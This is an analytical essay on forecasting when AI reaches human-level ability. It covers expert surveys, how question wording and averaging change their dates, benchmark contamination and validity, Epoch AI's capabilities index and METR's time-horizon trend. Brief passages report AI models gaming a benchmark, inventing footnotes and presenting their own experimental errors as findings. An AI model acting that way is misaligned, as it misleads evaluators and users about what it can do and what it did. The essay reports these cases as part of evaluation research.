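The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress. Over the same two periods, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the larger sample probably didn't cause the latest shift.

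Respondents changed their minds much less about the 32 specific tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A one-year shift on individual tasks gives little reason to expect the automation of everything 13 years sooner. Answers to the broad question may reflect a change of mood that didn't affect answers to the specific ones, or researchers may have decided that the last, hardest tasks would follow more quickly than they once thought.

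AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again. Even that round is now about two years old.

Comparisons with older surveys can mislead because surveys have defined HLMI differently. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", and the groups' median dates for a 50% chance of it ranged from 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060, but the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic, because Müller and Bostrom's definition was easier to meet. They meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so it could fail at the hardest professions and needn't be better or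 cheaper than people at any of them.

Most definitions put superintelligence well beyond HLMI, so using 2047 as the experts' date for superintelligence leaves out a step. AI Impacts asked 282 respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and say how soon machines would then be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

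### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would describe the same forecast either way. For example, someone who saw a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years would also answer "20 years" when asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%.

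The respondents' dates depended on whether they named years or probabilities. Those who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, around 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski sets out, show the same effect without any curve-fitting. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those who gave the chance by set dates, the median was 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The effect also appears in questions about single jobs. For retail salesperson, about 85% of those who named a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or sooner, but the other group's median chance for 2043 was only 50%.

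The reason for this is uncertain, but the first form does push answers in one direction, because asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it eventually will. Researchers who think it may never do so have no accurate number to give, and some respondents seem to have written enormous ones. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The second form also influences answers, because the periods it offered were all short compared with the centuries that some respondents had in mind.

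Grace and colleagues tried a third approach that didn't require respondents to name a date for human-level AI. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same pace. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because human-level performance in one area of AI is much less than human-level performance in all of them.

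### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Some respondents named years and others named probabilities. To combine their answers, an analyst first has to turn each set of points into a curve that gives the chance that the event has happened by each future year. The analyst then merges the curves into one. Adamczewski repeated both steps with different methods to see how much the result depended on the choice of method.

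For the first step, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass through two points but usually not three, so most of the curves don't match all of the respondent's answers. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. This happened because Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. That method treats a gap of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 99%, although a rise from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of it not happening from 1 in 17 to 1 in 100. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely badly.

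When Adamczewski switched to more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, the combined forecast hardly moved. Most of the original curves were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the combined result.

The second step mattered far more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 2%, 5% and 80%. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. If they put the chance by 2500 at 10%, 99% and 99%, the mean is 69% and the median is 99%. With the mean, one enthusiast raises the early figures and one sceptic holds down the late ones, so the combined curve starts rising sooner and takes much longer to approach certainty.

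The real answers about FAOL roughly follow this pattern. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves are close to zero and a minority are high. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%, so an average of 50% in those years is close to the views of few respondents.

Other ways of merging the curves also have problems. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work when a few people write numbers in the millions. Statisticians often recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, and if they say 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is about 5% both times. But the geometric mean fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

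Adamczewski's last change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, give them equal weight and produce a single forecast.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

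(Adamczewski calculates 2110 for FAOL, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116.) The year 2843 shows how a minority of respondents can delay the date when forecasts are combined by taking the mean. If a fifth of respondents keep the chance close to zero for centuries, the mean can't rise much above 80% until some of their curves start to climb, however certain everyone else is.

The reanalysis shows that defensible choices move the 50% date by decades while the survey answers stay the same, but it doesn't establish 2073 as the correct date. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. Weighting the questions equally is also a choice. Someone who thinks the FAOL wording misleads respondents should give that question less weight, which would make the date earlier. And if the two questions are about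 different events, 2073 isn't the date of either.

A single date also hides how much the experts disagree. In the merged forecast, a quarter of the curves put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Grace and colleagues' charts can make the experts seem to agree, because the band around the average curve is narrow. But the band shows how precisely the average is known, and with 2,778 respondents it is narrow even though they disagree widely. Adamczewski adds that "disagree" may not be quite the right word, because someone who would give a different date if the question were worded differently may not have a definite opinion about the date.

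### Who answers, and does it matter?

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients replied. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because a small trial had shown that payment raised the response rate. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey that 85% of people ignored, since researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open it.

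AI Impacts responds to this kind of criticism in its methodology *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few people can have quit because the survey's content annoyed them. The response rate is also normal for such a large mailing. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people, and another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%.

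Even a normal response rate can produce a skewed sample, so AI Impacts looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average recipient, women 66%, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia 84%. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than others, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast slightly earlier. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't drive the extinction result, but it isn't evidence about the dates.

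Selection bias can't explain the gaps between 2040 and 2057 or between 2047 and 2116, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the wordings within one group of respondents. Any bias in that group would affect both dates in each pair equally. It could still have shifted all the dates together, and nobody can measure by how much without answers from the people who didn't respond.

Building AI is a different skill from forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not necessarily forecast well. The *FAQ* also points out that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be very wrong, whatever the truth turns out to be, although their combined forecast could still be good.

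### A standing panel and its "median 2050"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, puts new questions to a standing panel each month instead of writing to thousands of researchers every year or so. The panel, known as LEAP, aims to map what experts and the public believe about AI and why, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political events. That record may not carry over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts had.

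In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
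- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post gives another definition, under which AGI arrives when a commercial product first beats "the top human performance" at nearly all work that isn't physical. This definition compares the system with the best people instead of the 90th percentile and sets no limit on cost. The institute presents its results under the longer definition, but the footnote leaves some doubt about which standard the panelists were using.

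In its headline, the institute gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, but the figures imply a less than even chance of AGI by then. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then forecast the year, assuming that this does happen, and the expert forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these percentages by 80% gives the overall chance, which is about 40% by 2050.

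| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.8 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also said 80%, so their median year of 2047 needs the same correction. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

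LEAP and AI Impacts define their targets differently, so their similar dates, 2050 and 2047, don't show that the experts agree. LEAP leaves out physical work, accepts failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, all of which should make its AGI arrive sooner than HLMI. But LEAP also requires a product that customers can buy and a majority of the panel that recognises it as AGI, and both could add years. On balance LEAP's target looks easier, yet after the correction its date for even odds is about a decade later than AI Impacts'. The two groups of experts may have different expectations, or LEAP's two-part question may produce later dates than AI Impacts' format does.

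A clear advantage of LEAP is that the same people can answer the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the sample stayed the same, these increases reflect real changes of mind.

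In the later wave, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as great as agriculture's. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second is built from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but some experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the panel's definition of AGI.

The institute has also had to correct how it described one of LEAP's results. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the panelists hadn't given those probabilities. They had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) best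 matched reality.

Suppose a survey asks panelists what share of them will choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the closest match to actual AI progress. One panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the others to call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 23%, although the first sees no chance of rapid progress. The closest match can also be a poor one, since AI might resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two even if it has never written a good novel.

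The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote that part of its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its AGI question also relies on a vote, but the panelists estimated the chance that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a probability.

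## How much do benchmark scores reveal about general ability?

Unlike opinion surveys about future AI, benchmarks test systems that already exist. Some scores have risen very fast. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

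Concluding from that score that GPT-6 Astra is good at mathematics means assuming that the model would do about as well on new problems of the same kind, that the marking is right, and that solving such problems takes the ability people mean by "mathematics". Concluding that AI will soon outsmart people at virtually everything requires the much bigger assumption that success in mathematics will extend to work such as nursing and diplomacy. Any one of these assumptions could be wrong on its own.

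### Questions the system has already seen

The text that language models learn from often includes benchmark questions and sometimes their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in a model's training text. If the model remembers all 30 answers and can solve half of the other 70, it scores 65%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests.

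The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability. It gives an AI real problems from open-source software and runs hidden tests on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Those two faults are worse together. If a hidden test accepts only the original programmer's version of a repair, a good programmer who has never seen that version will fail, but a model that remembers it will pass. If a tenth of the tests were like this, an excellent programmer would score around 90%, and a model could reach 95% only by remembering some of the original repairs.

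Researchers can check for contamination by testing the same skill on newer material. Epoch AI's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old. The models' training data probably included a lot of advice about it, so the researchers added the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a model that depended entirely on memorized advice should have done very badly at the newer game.

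Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using any of its questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train this way more than other developers do. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than their scores suggest.

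Models sometimes find a way around a test. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. That took some ingenuity, but a score obtained that way doesn't measure how well the model plays the game.

### Faulty tests and flattering comparisons

In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other people's benchmarks. In one batch of eight, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and couldn't reach a verdict on four because their makers had published too little information. Epoch AI chose which benchmarks to review, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole field, but they suggest that readers shouldn't assume a benchmark is sound.

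Whether a score is "above human level" also depends on which humans took the test. At Slay the Spire's basic setting, the best models win more than 90% of their games, a rate most casual players would be happy with. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. A headline could accurately use either comparison.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people to compare AI with. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, written with the help of hundreds of experts. By early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on it, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this gap to the way nearly all benchmarks are designed. Researchers need to run them quickly and repeatedly, which requires "clean" tasks with a definite end,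 but much of real work is messier. Such tests give professionals little credit for knowing the client or noticing that the instructions are wrong.

The small economic effect is weaker evidence against GDPval than it looks, because employers can take years to start using a new capability.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for an ability such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. The two standard checks are whether different tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity) and whether they agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

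The simplest model behind these checks treats each score as a mixture:

score on test i = λᵢ · f + eᵢ

Here *f* is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly test *i* reflects it, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the scores and *f* are on a standard scale and the eᵢ are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two mathematics tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate just as strongly with a test of essay writing, they probably measure something broader than mathematics.

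Two benchmarks can correlate across AI models without measuring the same ability. Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of models. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 14, but only because both increase with age. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better check on whether two benchmarks measure the same ability.

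*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policies. It also offers benchmark makers a checklist for establishing validity.

Tests designed for people also take some basic skills for granted. Anyone who can prove a difficult theorem can copy a page of text from one program to another, so nobody tests mathematicians on copying. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. Anthropic's Claude resorted to copying it block by block, and on a second attempt began reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

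Agents have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. But a system that can do something people find hard may still fail at something they find easy, because machines don't acquire skills in the same order as people.

### Which tasks get tested?

If someone drew 100 tasks at random from everything that people do, and an AI passed all of them, we could be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 3% of human tasks. (If it failed at 3%, its chance of passing all 100 would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%.) This would be excellent evidence for the claim. But no benchmark maker draws tasks this way, and some deliberately exclude whole industries. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, left out industries such as government and real estate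 to track the fields where the best models will matter most. This is reasonable for their purpose, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence that AI can outsmart humans at "virtually everything".

AI systems score much lower on tests made of whole jobs than on tests made of short questions. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety took real projects from freelance websites and checked whether AI agents could complete them to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post points out that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, although it had scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test of AGI.

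In another test of realistic office work, Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, fully solved 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. The stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would notice only by combining several sources, which makes their failures harder to catch.

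Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got a far more favourable result. They took more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. AI already performed well across a wide range of tasks and was improving quickly. But the study included only text-based tasks, which suit language models, and judged each task separately. A freelance project fails if any important part of it fails, so an AI can do most parts of such projects well and still complete very few of them.

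### What happens when a benchmark is full

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says one to three years. FrontierMath's hardest tier took about 14 months.

AI can keep improving after it saturates a benchmark, and it may still not have mastered the subject. A mathematician far better than GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher on FrontierMath's Tier 4. FrontierMath's problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, so the test doesn't cover choosing a question worth asking or explaining the result to a colleague.

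Benchmark makers want tests that current models find hard, so a low score at launch partly reflects their choice of problems. When scores approach 100%, researchers move on to something harder. How capable AI looks therefore depends on whether someone looks at new benchmarks, which models struggle with, or old ones, on which they score near the maximum.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI tries to get around saturation by combining benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different exams. If model A takes tests 1 and 2 while model B takes tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, which helps show whether test 1 is harder than test 3. With enough overlap, a computer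 can estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, calls this "stitching".

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4.

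| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's, and the other two come from putting higher values into the formula. ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 very well, but it hardly distinguishes a model at 164 from one at 174. WeirdML separates the first pair less sharply but still helps distinguish the second.

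How much a one-point gain on the index improves a model's performance depends on the benchmark and the model's current score. Each point multiplies the model's odds of success by e^α, where α varies by benchmark. This raises the odds by about 23% on ARC-AGI and 8% on WeirdML. If a model succeeds about half the time, a point adds about five percentage points to its score on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML, but it adds almost nothing on either benchmark if the model's score is already near the top.

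The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If Epoch AI had put the two reference models at 0 and 1 instead, Fable 5.2 would have scored 2.2. It makes sense to say that the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-5 is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5 because 174 is 16% more than 150.

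Even that comparison depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. Researchers can check this fairly well in the middle of a curve, where scores are spread out, but much less well at the ends, where very different models get similar scores.

### Why the index has no mark for "human"

Epoch AI's index can't show when AI reaches human level, because the calculation includes only AI models and the scale has no upper limit. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version, adds human baselines and draws them as lines across the chart. But it drops eight benchmarks that people find easy, and those are the tests on which people are most likely to beat AI.

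Such tests are awkward mathematically because the formula gives each person or model a single number, *C*, and a higher score on the same test requires a higher *C*. Suppose a person scores 95% on test P and 20% on test Q, while a model scores 40% on P and 90% on Q. The person's *C* would have to be higher than the model's to fit the first result and lower to fit the second. The formula works for comparing AI models because they tend to find the same things hard, but people often find different things hard than AI models do.

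A human mark would also show only when AI had passed people on average across the chosen benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, lists five groups of these benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of them covers physical work, so a model could score 300 without being able to change a tyre.

Epoch AI publishes separate values for some subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 in software engineering. A mathematics value of 170 means that the model did as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with 170 overall. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, and by late October Astra's overall value was 169.

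These differences look small because the measure compares each model with other models. If every model is brilliant at mathematics and poor at judging what a client wants, none will look uneven. In Kan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model has trouble working out what the user wanted, though it can solve extremely hard problems. That is one reviewer's impression, but Epoch AI has found something similar in its own office.

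### Can AI do the work of the people who test it?

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders checked the result against the requirements they would apply to an employee. The average score is the share of requirements met, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

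The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart it designed, even though it had plenty of examples of the house style to follow.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a bias that was kept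 out of the scores because people did the grading.

The 17-point gap is good evidence that models with the same index value can differ a lot at a particular kind of work, but it isn't precise. Suppose that a model's score on a task would typically vary by 20 points if it tried again. With 11 tasks, the average would vary by about 6 points and the difference between two models by about 8.5. A gap of 17 would then be twice the typical variation, which is probably more than luck. (It is also a gap on Epoch AI's tasks, and a law firm might find that the order is reversed.)

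The result that no model met the standard on any task needs careful interpretation. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. Hong and colleagues are open about this, but someone who reads only the headline wouldn't know.

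An average of 65% or 82% also doesn't show how close AI is to passing. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1 in 5,500 |
| 82% | about 1 in 53 |
| 97% | 54% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easy ones first, in which case the rest would take longer. Still, the example shows how a model can improve steadily for a long time without passing any tasks, then start passing most of them after a fairly small further gain. Failing every task is therefore good evidence that AI couldn't do these jobs in November 2026, but poor evidence about whether it will be able to do them in 2028.

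All of this work happens at a computer, and benchmarks provide much less evidence about physical work. Stewart mentions that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in how people assemble IKEA furniture. This requires a model to understand a physical object, but a person still does the assembly. The Remote Labor Index covers only digital projects, and Li and colleagues covered only text. A forecaster who expects machines to outdo nurses and plumbers can argue that very capable AI will help design better robots, but the benchmarks described here don't measure whether it can.

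### When tests make AI look worse than it is

Tests can also understate what a system can do. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Human researchers can make the same mistake, and a reader who sees only the final scores can't notice it.

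Spending more on computing doesn't always raise scores. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test on which agents passed 26.2% of tasks overall but averaged 2.6% at the hardest level. One run used $630 of computing and succeeded at 2.9%. Low scores on tasks like these seem to reflect a real limit of the models of that time.

The software around a model can also affect its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, argues that this is a fair way to test a product that normally preserves its reasoning this way. But OpenAI's chart compared the result with the scores of older models run under less favourable conditions, so it probably made the improvement look bigger than it was. MindStudio also says that ARC Prize, the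 organisation behind the test, cautioned that a nearly perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

Faulty marking also makes scores understate ability when the tests reject correct answers, as with SWE-bench Verified. And most benchmarks need an answer key, so they can't measure whether a system can solve problems that nobody has solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 has solved two in theoretical physics.

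### What a good score does establish

Benchmarks are better for disproving the claim that AI can't do a task than for showing what AI will never do. A system that succeeds on a new and correctly marked task can do that task at least some of the time, which is enough to refute anyone who said that no machine could. A failure proves less, because a better prompt, a larger budget or next year's model may succeed.

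Benchmark scores are also useful for comparing models that took the same test under the same conditions. Contamination may have inflated some scores, but it can't plausibly explain why AI also improved at unpublished problems, a newly released game and open questions in physics. The improvement since 2025 is real and covers many kinds of work that people do on a computer. Benchmark scores don't show how much of the remaining work it covers, because nobody has yet put those tasks into a benchmark.

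## Can present trends be extended to superhuman ability?

The claim is about AI systems that don't exist yet, so forecasters usually judge it by taking a measure that has risen steadily in existing systems and extending the trend. Since 2025 the most popular trend has come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote in 2025 that many people first encounter the argument that AI will matter a great deal through METR's benchmark.

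### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's graph shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It is a measure of difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work by itself. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes it several times faster than a person would.

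METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI agent then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

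p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from ten to twenty, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%:

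80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. The 99% horizon is about 7 minutes when β is 1 and about 20 seconds when β is 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

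### How fast have horizons grown?

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR said that if this continued, in under five years AI agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

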